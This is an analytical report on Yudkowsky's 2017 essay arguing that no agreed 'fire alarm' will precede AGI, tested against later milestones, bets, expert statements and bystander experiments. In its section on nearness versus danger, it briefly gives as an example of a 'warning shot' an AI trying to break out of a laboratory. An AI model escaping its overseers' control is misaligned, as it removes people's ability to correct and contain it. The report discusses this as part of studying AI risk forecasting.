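# The 2017 forecast that no fire alarm would precede AGI, and what the expert warnings of 2023 showed

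## What did the 2017 essay predict?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who works on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that nothing short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself would bring people to agree openly that AGI was near and that the time had come to act. AGI means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Yudkowsky made the prediction in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded, published on its blog on 13 October 2017 (MIRI, 2017).

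In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI training, and leading scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Whether these events refute Yudkowsky's 2017 forecast depends on exactly what he predicted. His essay made several separate predictions, with more qualifications than its title suggests.

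Writers on AGI call the passage of AI beyond human ability "takeoff." A sudden takeoff happens within days to months and gives outsiders little warning, while a gradual one follows years of visible progress that the public has many chances to notice. Yudkowsky thought there was a substantial chance that the world would learn of AGI as abruptly as it had learned of the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, but he meant the forecast to hold for both kinds of takeoff.

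### The plan to wait

Some people held in 2017 that AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful work yet on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Yudkowsky objected that this view depended on some later event revealing that AGI was close, and on everyone then recognising it and starting work. Few people state this plan outright, and nobody had specified the event.

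Andrew Ng, one of the best-known machine-learning researchers of the time, held that such work was premature. He compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work productively on something so far off. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, later wrote that he expected warning signs before AGI, like canaries in a coal mine, and ample time to prepare once they appeared. His article was shared on the Effective Altruism Forum (Aryeh Englander, 2020, *New article from Oren Etzioni*).

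Yudkowsky first replies with an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, no sensible person would ignore it and go back to other work. (In Russell's later version, retold in Time, the aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an out-of-office reply.) Yudkowsky adds that someone who meant to start later would have a schedule of which tasks to begin and how long before the landing to begin them. He knew of no convincing schedule of this kind for AGI, and he regarded casual talk of starting later as procrastination.

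The analogy is weak at one point, because astronomers who see a spaceship know that it is coming and roughly when, and Ng doubted that we know this about AGI. The rest of Yudkowsky's case therefore challenges the confidence that AGI is distant. Inventors have misjudged even their own breakthroughs by decades, as Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi did. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, whereas most commentators judge from average knowledge. Researchers also judge the difficulty of AGI by how hard today's tools are to use, even though, by an estimate Yudkowsky accepts, one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier. If nobody can forecast the date, confident claims that AGI is near are also unjustified, as Yudkowsky accepts.

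### Smoke, alarms and common knowledge

In the essay's analogy, smoke is evidence that AGI may be near, though a reasonable person can still dispute it. Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of fire, although most people would say that it warns of one. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a stronger sign. Yet people who will sit still in smoke, as groups of students did in a well-known 1968 experiment, will get up for an alarm. He argues that the alarm works by changing what people believe about each other. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

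Philosophers and game theorists call the resulting state common knowledge. They distinguish it from mutual knowledge, in which each person knows the thing but may not know whether anyone else does. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him so. Each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end, even though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

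Let E(p) mean "everyone knows that p". Mutual knowledge of p requires only E(p), while common knowledge also requires E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on without end.

Every researcher in the field might privately believe AGI is near enough that we should act, and the field might still do nothing, because each researcher hides the worry and reads the others' calm as disbelief. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. More signs that AGI is near would add to the private worry without correcting the misreading. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing before AGI would correct it.

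Common knowledge is a very demanding standard because it requires everyone to know something, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Hardly any belief that millions of people hold would strictly meet it, so a forecast that common knowledge won't appear would be almost certain to come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge and common belief, for cases where the strict kind seems out of reach. A fair test of Yudkowsky's forecast needs a weaker standard of this kind, requiring only that most of the people concerned think it reasonable to act, and that most of them think most of the others agree.

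### Nearness and danger

An alarm about AGI could establish either that AGI is coming soon or that it could kill us. People can accept one claim without the other. An enthusiast may expect AGI in five years and look forward to it, while a philosopher may think it deadly but a century away.

Yudkowsky's wording is mostly about how soon AGI will arrive. He denies that there will be an accepted sign of AGI "10 years, 5 years, or 2 years beforehand", and he writes of AGI "being imminent". Some readers have taken him to mean a sign that AGI is dangerous. Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research project AI Impacts, paraphrased him as predicting that no development in AI would prove clearly enough that AGI "is a problem", though she allowed that she might have misunderstood him. The FAQ page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* uses different terms for the two ideas. A "warning shot" shows that AI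 is dangerous, as when an AI tries to break out of a laboratory. A "fire alarm" shows that AGI is near, as when an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agree that general human-level reasoning will soon follow.

The essay makes it easy to confuse whether AGI is near with whether it is dangerous. Leaving a building makes sense only if the fire is dangerous, and Yudkowsky took the danger of AGI as given. To justify acting, he needed to show only that AGI was near, but a reader from outside alignment research needed to be convinced of both. The same two questions had been confused in an earlier dispute over *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey of what AI researchers believed. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected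 that he had not addressed the explanation that made the book influential.

### The five claims

Yudkowsky did not number his predictions. Five of them run through the essay, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's words | Nearness or danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No agreed sign will come before AGI | "no unmistakable sign before then that everyone knows and agrees on" | Nearness |
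| 2. It will not become common knowledge that acting is socially safe | "without fear of looking stupid or frightened" | Both: the talk is of nearness, the action is against danger |
| 3. Prominent experts will dismiss the worry to the end | "will still be writing articles decrying the folly of fretting" | Danger for heads of research groups, nearness for the average researcher |
| 4. Any general panic will be a coincidence, badly reasoned and about minor dangers | "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers" | Both |
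| 5. Institutions will not turn competent after a shock | "no threshold crossed, that suddenly causes people to wake up" | Danger, though the shock may be a sign of nearness |

Claim 1 would fail if some milestone short of AGI led former sceptics and long-time believers to roughly agree on how many years remained. Somebody always dissents, so a reasonable reading of "everyone" allows dissent about as marginal as doubt that smoking causes cancer. The claim could be disproved at any time before AGI arrives but could not be confirmed until then, so each year without an agreed sign supports it only slightly.

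Claim 2 is about reputations. Evidence against it would be a time when a scientist, minister or executive could call for costly action on AGI without losing standing, and could be confident of that beforehand. Counting the people who speak up cannot show whether such a time has come, because some people speak up while it is still embarrassing. Asking people what they think their colleagues believe would be more informative.

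Yudkowsky makes two predictions in claim 3. The first is that when only the last piece of AGI is missing, the average machine-learning researcher will still think AGI is very difficult and far off, because they will not personally know how to build it. A survey of researchers' timelines taken shortly before AGI could refute this. The second is that the heads of major research groups will still be mocking the fear of extinction and pointing to "real, respectable concerns" such as biased loan-approval software. This second prediction is weaker than it looks, because two or three prestigious sceptics would make it true even if all their peers had changed sides. It is interesting only as a claim about the prevailing opinion among laboratory heads, and a majority of them openly conceding the danger would count heavily against that claim.

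Claim 4 is conditional, so it goes untested if no panic occurs. Yudkowsky predicts that if one does occur, a film will trigger it, the reasoning behind it will be terrible, its timing will match real progress only by accident, and people will fear the wrong things. A public alarm that followed a real advance in AI and focused on extinction or loss of control would contradict nearly all of these predictions. He does not say how large an alarm must be to count as a "general social panic", and a letter from specialists does not obviously qualify.

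Claim 5 would be false if a government or company that had dismissed the danger responded to a shock within a year or two by adopting binding, lasting measures against the main danger. The time limit and the conditions are this report's reconstruction. Yudkowsky's own standard is that the institution reacts the way you would want it to, and a determined critic could always say that a reaction fell short of that.

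### The hedges

Yudkowsky predicts that no sign of approaching AGI will be beyond dispute. This claim is less absolute than sentences like "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." make it sound. He states that he is not denying every "possible equivalent of smoke", and he thought he might already have seen some in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go.

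Yudkowsky also allows that opinion may shift. Late on, a flood of alarming research papers might lead even self-described sceptics to venture that AGI is perhaps 15 years away, and the signs might become so blatant that people feel free to say 10. This seems to conflict with his denial that there will be any "socially accepted sign" ten years ahead. The two passages are consistent only if people can feel free to say "maybe ten years" without there being general agreement that it is true. He does seem to mean this, since he expects the disagreement to persist through the last years or months. Open talk of short timelines by respectable people therefore cannot by itself refute him, since he said it might happen.

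Yudkowsky does not count support from famous people as a fire alarm either. He lists Bostrom's book, Elon Musk's tweet about it and Russell's public support as events that had already widened the range of what people could say, and he thinks there may be more of them. He also grants that some future surprise might clear up the general uncertainty about AGI, though he cannot see how.

He is also surer of some of the five claims than of others. He calls the flood of papers "an implausibly specific scenario" that he made up for the sake of concreteness, and the laboratory heads who mock to the last (claim 3) are part of that scenario. Just afterwards, in a passage that he introduces with "no matter how the details play out", he denies that there will be an agreed sign, denies that people will be able to act without nervousness, and makes the remark about panic. Those are the fairest claims to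 hold him to. When MIRI announced the essay, it highlighted the more cautious lines, including the estimate that people would probably stay in "our present epistemic state until very near the end", meaning that they would be unable to tell how many further insights AGI requires.

### The law of continued failure

Claim 5 rests on what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. He imagines a country that uses a plain nine-digit number, evidently modeled on the American Social Security number, as the password for each person's bank accounts and credit applications. Then a leak exposes a hundred million of these numbers. Yudkowsky expects the country to keep using them, because a country able to respond sensibly to the leak would have been able to see beforehand that the scheme was foolish.

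The argument assumes that responding well to a shock takes the same competence as avoiding the mistake in the first place, and that the institution is failing massively and obviously at something well within a competent body's ability. If both are true, the institution will still lack that competence when the next shock comes. Yudkowsky exempts institutions that get nearly everything right and fail at a step or two, since it is reasonable to hope those failures can be corrected. He does not extend the exemption to the authorities on AI, and complains that some of them had tried to divert talk of existential risk to the security of self-driving cars.

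He thinks individuals behave in much the same way. In MIRI's early years, people who had donated the previous year were likely to donate again, while those who had planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. In experiments, paying people for accuracy reduces overconfidence and political bias but doesn't eliminate them, and believing that a lot is at stake is a vaguer incentive than money. He advises anyone who means to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can and to publish it, so that they feel some embarrassment if it is obviously careless.

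The premise about competence is the doubtful one, because foresight and reaction are different skills. A legislature may fail to act on a forecast because nobody can prove the harm, then act on a disaster because voters insist. The law also rules out only sudden improvement, so institutions could still learn slowly. Grace describes a gradual alternative in which embarrassment slows people down, but concern and action keep increasing without any threshold. If institutions improved this way over several years, claim 5 would still hold as worded, but it would do little to support Yudkowsky's argument that waiting for the next event to prompt action is hopeless.

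### Would you still feel uncertain if everyone agreed?

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who hesitate to act. Someone might think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years and find this too uncertain to act on. He asks her to imagine that everyone else also believes 50%, and that everyone considers it right to carry out some policy P at that probability. Yudkowsky argues that if she now feels ready to act, even though the odds have not changed, her nervousness was never about the date. He similarly argues that people who watch smoke come under a door believe they doubt there is a fire, when they actually fear looking foolish.

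This is a little too quick, because the imagined world differs from the real one in more than how embarrassing it is to act. If everyone on Earth had arrived at 50%, many of them by their own reasoning, her own estimate would deserve more trust. Many policies also work only if others join in. A laboratory that stops training alone may fall behind its rivals, whereas a halt that everyone considers right has some chance of holding. So a person could sensibly hesitate alone and act with others, without caring how she looks. The thought experiment works better for things that one person can do alone, such as spending some evenings on alignment research. If she would find those evenings worthwhile if everyone agreed, but finds them premature because they don't, other people's opinion was probably the obstacle.

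Yudkowsky adds that the agreement would be of little use to someone who had waited for it. Once everybody accepted the date and the policy, P would no longer be short of people, and whoever had waited would have missed the years when help was scarce. He thinks it far more likely that the agreement will never come, and that people will feel just as nervous and uncertain about acting however close AGI gets.

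## Could any sign of approaching AGI be agreed on in advance?

Yudkowsky supports the claim that no agreed sign will come before AGI with examples of people who were close to a breakthrough and misjudged it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in December 1942 he produced one in Chicago. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

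All three men said something of the kind, but Yudkowsky simplifies their remarks slightly. In a speech in France in 1908, Wilbur recalled making the fifty-years remark after a discouraging summer of glider trials, though the figure differs in other tellings. Fermi's remark comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and explained, when Isidor Rabi pressed him, that he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi then tested the question, and within months experiments by his group and Szilard's had made a chain reaction look much more likely. Rutherford cannot have been talking about fission, as Yudkowsky says he was, because nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. He meant splitting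 atoms by firing particles at them, which has never become a practical source of power.

Examples of the opposite mistake are also easy to find. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni recalls that the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic, led people to think human-level intelligence was near. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. He argues that an expert who doesn't see how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so the feeling is weak evidence about the date.

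### What Szilard could measure

The bomb's history also includes a warning that came in time. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped draft. They told him that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain in the immediate future, and that extremely powerful bombs might follow. This was three years before Fermi's reactor and six before Hiroshima. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium with an initial budget of $6,000.

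The letter does not refute claim 1. Szilard and Einstein warned one man in private, while Szilard was urging other physicists to keep their results secret, and most of the world did learn about the bomb from the headlines about Hiroshima. But the letter does count against Yudkowsky's view that people in the past usually had no clue what was coming, because some of them had a very good clue years ahead.

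Physicists who disagreed about whether anyone could build a working nuclear pile could still agree beforehand on what would settle the question, because they knew what to measure. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n rounds, a single fission has led to k^n fissions in the latest round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, it grows until something stops it.

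Nobody has a number like this for AGI. Yudkowsky says that to know AGI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and that we are unlikely to know this until we have nearly all of them. This seems to be his best reason, and it does not depend on the anecdotes. It also suggests that he would be wrong if we had a theory of intelligence good enough for us to know which signs to watch for.

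### Deep Blue and the discount on milestones

Without such a theory, people watch for impressive feats. Yudkowsky objects that the first feats are a biased sample. We don't know in advance how much thought a task requires or how far a machine can get with shortcuts, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty we most overestimated. Some people once thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess requires less than they had supposed.

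Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that some feat is 90% likely if it is. Let c be the chance of seeing the feat even if AGI is still far off. By Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies your odds by 0.9/c. If you put c at 10%, your estimate rises from 20% to 69%. If you think the feat could always have been achieved with narrow tricks and put c at 60%, it rises only to 27%. Two people can therefore see the same feat and end up 42 points apart without either making a mistake in reasoning. A feat could serve as an alarm only if people agreed on c beforehand and didn't revise it afterwards.

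AlphaGo divided people in this way. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to one game, and he says he changed his views significantly. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that it was "a human victory", because DeepMind's team had done the clever part.

### The panel's two answers

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, from the audience, to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident could not be done in the next two years. Most of them had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. Nobody answered at first, but eventually two panelists did, sounding less sure than before. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, on which the best recent result was between 50 and 60%.

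A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers cannot resolve from grammar alone. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the bag because it is too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the bag. A reader has to know something about trophies and bags to tell which is meant.

Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panelists had no model of future progress at all. The silence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because he had asked for the *least* impressive feat that would be impossible within two years, and answering that requires knowing the exact limit of what two years of work could do. A person can be sure that nobody will build a robot surgeon by next Christmas without knowing where that limit is.

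Both answers also turned out to be right. When Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, he noted that a paper had since reported up to 70% on Winograd schemas and that the prediction had one year left to run. The next big gain came in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a LessWrong post that reproduces Etzioni's article with a critic's replies, says the score rose from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for humans. The prediction therefore held for its two years, but other language models passed 90% later in 2019. The dishwasher task is still difficult, as the bet described below shows.

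Passing 90% set off no alarm. Another commenter on the same post argues that the format is so rigid that a system can be trained to do well on it, and that human-level accuracy would be much less impressive than fooling an expert in open conversation. This is a good argument, and Yudkowsky expected people to make it.

### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020, Etzioni partly answered Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had said what the alarm would be. He wanted to replace speculation with something empirical, and named four developments to watch for, his "canaries". If they happened, he told Stanford HAI, AI would be "a lot closer than we thought", and if they did not, AGI was still decades or even centuries away. In October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, he said that none had happened.

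The canary Etzioni found most interesting was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. In machine learning, he said, people choose the problem, label the data and decide what counts as success, and the machine does only the last step. He compared it to baby penguins, who eat fish but do not catch any. John Etchemendy, the philosopher interviewing him, thought this the best of the four canaries. Even *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which criticized his argument, agreed that such a machine would mean human-level AI was very close, but did not expect one within ten years. By late 2026 this canary had arrived in part. AI agents write and run machine-learning experiments and can propose new ones, but people still choose most of the questions. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the choosing the machine must do, which Etzioni did not specify.

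Etzioni also proposed human-level self-driving cars as a warning sign, and wrote that limited deployment would not count. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by the company's own analyses they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. They do not drive everywhere a person can, and people disagree about whether this is human-level driving or a special case limited to well-mapped areas.

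His AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans. Google's experimental system AMIE has outscored primary-care doctors on most measures in text consultations with actors playing patients. This warning sign seems to have partly appeared, though the consultations tested interviewing more than the rest of a doctor's hospital work.

The last canary Etzioni proposed was a system able to hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could not do this. When he told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do, it didn't know. Chatbots have plainly been able to hold such dialogues since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In surveys taken afterwards, AI researchers gave earlier dates for human-level AI than they had before, but they did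 not converge on a date, and no general agreement followed that it was time to prepare.

Etzioni promised that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and identify red lines, but he never said how much time or why there would be any. The critic objected that if the canaries are so demanding that human-level AI must be close when they collapse, they leave little time to prepare, and if they collapse early enough to leave plenty of time, a sceptic can reasonably deny that they mean much. The critic compared the plan to funding disease control only once a local epidemic has begun to spread.

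An intermediate sign could in principle avoid this problem. Something that reliably came fifteen years before AGI would be useful even if it were not at all close to AGI itself. But as Yudkowsky observes, to know the interval we would need to have watched AGI being developed on many other planets.

### The alarm that someone did pull

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), posted on LessWrong in April, urged the leaders of effective altruism to warn that dangerous AI might be close. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk. The writer pointed to a single week's papers, including those on Google's large language model PaLM and on connecting such models to robots, and gave a probability above 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. The writer wanted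 a campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power, and asked whose job in the movement it was to pull the alarm. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, relayed the plea in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

By 10 April the writer had withdrawn the post as "rash and ill-conceived". They kept the estimate of when roughly human-level AI might arrive but retracted the statement that "we should pull the fire-alarm", partly because the post had no clear goal and partly because they now doubted that AI built in this way would improve itself very quickly.

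The commenters were open about their worry, so this does not really look like pluralistic ignorance, in which a worried person is shamed into keeping quiet. One person who knew some of the movement's leaders said that the week's progress had upset them too, and offered to advocate any strategy that looked likely to work. Others feared that a successful alarm would produce hasty bans aimed at looking decisive. They objected that people who hear a fire alarm need to do only one simple thing, which is to leave the building, and nobody could say what the equivalent was for AGI. Yudkowsky's analogy does not address this problem, and an agreed date for AGI would not solve it.

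The writer's three to seven years run from 2025 to 2029, so the forecast is still open.

### Seven conditions and $500

The forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim much overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version running to 2030 at three to one in their favour. One reader took the even bet for $500 a side, and another staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

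This bet is about as close as anyone has come to agreeing on signs in advance, with exact thresholds and something at stake. It was over within two years. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett did not think he had technically lost yet, but he could see that he was going to.

Before conceding, he reviewed his own conditions and decided that nearly all of them had been poor. The table lists his reasons alongside the situation since then.

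| Condition | Barnett's judgement in hindsight | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, so 80% would not show great competence | Averages are well above 80%; "every subject" is a stricter test and harder to confirm |
| A training run of more than 10^30 operations, or on $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Would follow if computing power kept doubling every six months for 3.5 more years | Unclear, since companies rarely publish the cost of a single run |
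| Above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met in 2024 |
| Above 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS | Wrong programs could pass the tests | Unclear; developers have moved on to other coding tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others may have exaggerated how hard gold is | Met in 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Still thought the original bet sound | Still unmet in 2025 |
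| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles for Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime | Still unmet in 2025; proof would require error rates from Tesla |

In terms of the earlier sum, Barnett set c low when he made the bet and raised it afterwards. He had good grounds for raising it. He had relied on other people's statements that MATH was difficult, and when he downloaded the problems he found that ordinary software could solve some of them. The previous record of 6.9% was so low partly because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. Part of his discount also predated his loss, since he wrote shortly after offering the bet that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

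Still, Barnett had examined the signs closely only once they started to appear. One of the people betting against him was not persuaded by his excuse about MATH and offered to replace the test with whatever he had thought MATH was, at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless once and did not want to do the work of finding another test.

The bet changed Barnett's mind, though how much depends on the definition of AGI. For AI that "radically transform[s] the human condition", his median date moved from about 2070 to 2047. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, it moved from about 2030 to 2025. A commenter told him that he should now accept the original alarm's timeline of three to seven years, since he had set up the bet to test it and had lost early. He refused, arguing that regulation or war could delay the large effects for a long time after the software became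 impressive. He had named his signs in public and seen them appear ahead of schedule, but he still disagreed with the person who had raised the alarm by about two decades.

The thread also contains some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that outsiders lag behind the leading project. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public saw it. That lag is small compared with the decades by which he says outsiders' judgments are off.

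### Turing's test and the olympiad

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if a questioner could not tell it from a person in conversation. Etzioni rejected the test as an early warning because he thought that human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a machine passed it. Etchemendy disagreed, and told him in the Stanford HAI conversation that systems which did well on the test were built to fool people, for instance by changing the subject. Etzioni agreed that the test as usually run measures human gullibility, and described a tougher version. He would give the machine the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, before any chat about films or the weather.

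Machines have since passed versions of both. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 710 and 700 out of 800 on the two main parts of the SAT. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, as Turing had suggested. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Etzioni wanted a longer and more methodical examination, so he could fairly say that no machine has yet passed his version. Still, the Turing test was for decades the most famous test in the field, and this result was in the news for only a few days.

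A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had a stronger claim to be a fire alarm, since some people had said beforehand that it would be one. The FAQ page on AGI fire alarms used it as its example. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* expressed the view that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, no other fundamental barrier would remain. Michael Vassar, the other party to that bet, asked in advance how winning such a bet might get people to update their views.

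Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they all failed on the sixth, and includes solving the hardest problem of the 2026 contest among its low-end predictions for that year. That forecast is sensible, and it also shows how quickly a gold medal went from being an alarm to being a step towards solving the hardest problem.

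Some people now dismiss an achievement before any AI has managed it. A commenter on *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* holds that failing this set of visual puzzles proves a system is not AGI, but that solving it would not prove the system is. This is logically consistent, since a bad chess player may lack general intelligence and Deep Blue, which played well, lacked it too. But a test used this way can only provide reassurance, so no rise in ARC scores can count as an alarm, including the steep rise since then.

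### How far the discounts can go

Signs did appear, and people reinterpreted them. Most of the reinterpretations were reasonable taken singly, but even weak evidence adds up. Suppose each of seven milestones deserves only the multiplier of 1.5 from the earlier example. If the milestones were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 17, raising a 20% probability to 81%. They are not independent, because the same improvement in language models lies behind most of them, so the right answer is a good deal lower than 81%. It is still above 20%, however, so a person who explained away each milestone and stayed at 20% has made an error somewhere.

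Many people did revise their forecasts. A machine-learning researcher commenting on the 2022 alarm had once put AGI 60 to 90 years away. The estimate fell to 40 to 60 years after AlphaGo and 15 to 30 after GPT-2, and by April 2022 the researcher gave an 80% probability to AGI arriving in the next 2 to 15 years. For this person, the milestones worked quite well as evidence that AGI was getting closer. Barnett was more surprised by the result of a bet he had designed himself, but his forecast was still 2047.

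Claim 1 has held up as of late 2026, mostly for the reason Yudkowsky gave, that any sign short of AGI is open to argument. He also predicted that if one person proposed an alarm, the next would propose something completely different. Etzioni's four canaries and the seven conditions of the bet both include self-driving cars but otherwise overlap very little.

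## Why do groups ignore smoke, and do alarms cure it?

Yudkowsky draws on an experiment with students in a room that filled with smoke to support his prediction that acting on AGI will not become socially safe before AGI arrives. There are several possible reasons why the students stayed, and some fit his argument better than others. The experiment had no fire alarm, so the idea that an alarm would have made them leave needs separate evidence.

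### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student first filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Once he had finished two pages, the experimenters blew white powder that looked like smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way window to see whether he would report it. They stopped if he had not done so within six minutes of noticing the smoke, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

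| Who was in the room | Number tested | Reported the smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student alone | 24 students | 18 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 1 student (10%) |
| Three students, none of them actors | 8 groups (24 students) | 3 groups (38%) |

Half of the students who were alone reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. In the groups of three, only one of the 24 students reported it in the first four minutes. The students who sat with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and went on with the questionnaire.

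Comparing the 38% of groups that reported with the 75% of lone students who did understates the effect of being in a group, because any of the three students could have reported. If each had behaved independently, as they would have done alone, all three would have failed to report with probability 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so about 98% of groups should have produced a report. If each student in a group reports independently with probability q, the group produces a report with probability 1 − (1 − q)³. This equals 3/8 when q is about 14.5%, compared with 75% for a student alone.

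Eight groups is a small sample, so three out of eight gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the true rate, from about 9% to 76%. Even 76% is well below 98%, though, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

The sessions with actors produced the most dramatic number, but they are weaker evidence of a mistake. As Grace points out, people in groups normally share information and partly defer to one another, so a student who sees two others unbothered by the smoke has some reason to think it harmless. The groups of three real students are more worrying, because most of the students still sat there even though none of them knew anything the others didn't.

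### Why the students stayed

One explanation is that the students feared looking foolish. A student suspects a fire but doesn't want to be seen running away from steam. Grace calls this "fear shame". Another explanation is that they took each other's calm as evidence. A student can't tell what the white stuff is, sees two people working quietly, and concludes that it is probably nothing. A third is that each student left the reporting to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

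Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people took each other's calm as evidence that there was no danger. They considered whether the young men had been playing a game of chicken, but rejected the idea because those who had stayed said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several thought it was smog that the experimenters had let in to imitate city life. Two students, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this did not seem to bother them.

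These interviews are weak evidence. Nearly all the students also said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room, which can't be true of most of them, given how much the presence of others changed their behavior. A student who didn't want to look scared might also have convinced himself that the smoke was steam. Yudkowsky's explanation, pluralistic ignorance, is that people hide their alarm to avoid embarrassment and then mistake each other's calm for a sign that nothing is wrong. The smoke experiment fits this explanation about as well as it fits the simpler one its designers preferred.

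Diffusion of responsibility has better support from another experiment that Darley and Latané published in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another speaker apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it too. The students could not see one another, so neither embarrassment nor other people's calm explains the difference very well.

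Some evidence also suggests that embarrassment keeps people in groups from acting. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present. If alcohol speeds up helping by making people care less about being watched, then worry about being watched is part of what normally holds them back.

The explanations imply different cures. If people are embarrassed to leave, it helps to make it common knowledge that leaving is fine. If they believe the smoke is steam, they need better evidence about the smoke, or at least about what the others privately think. If each person is leaving the job to somebody else, common knowledge may make things worse.

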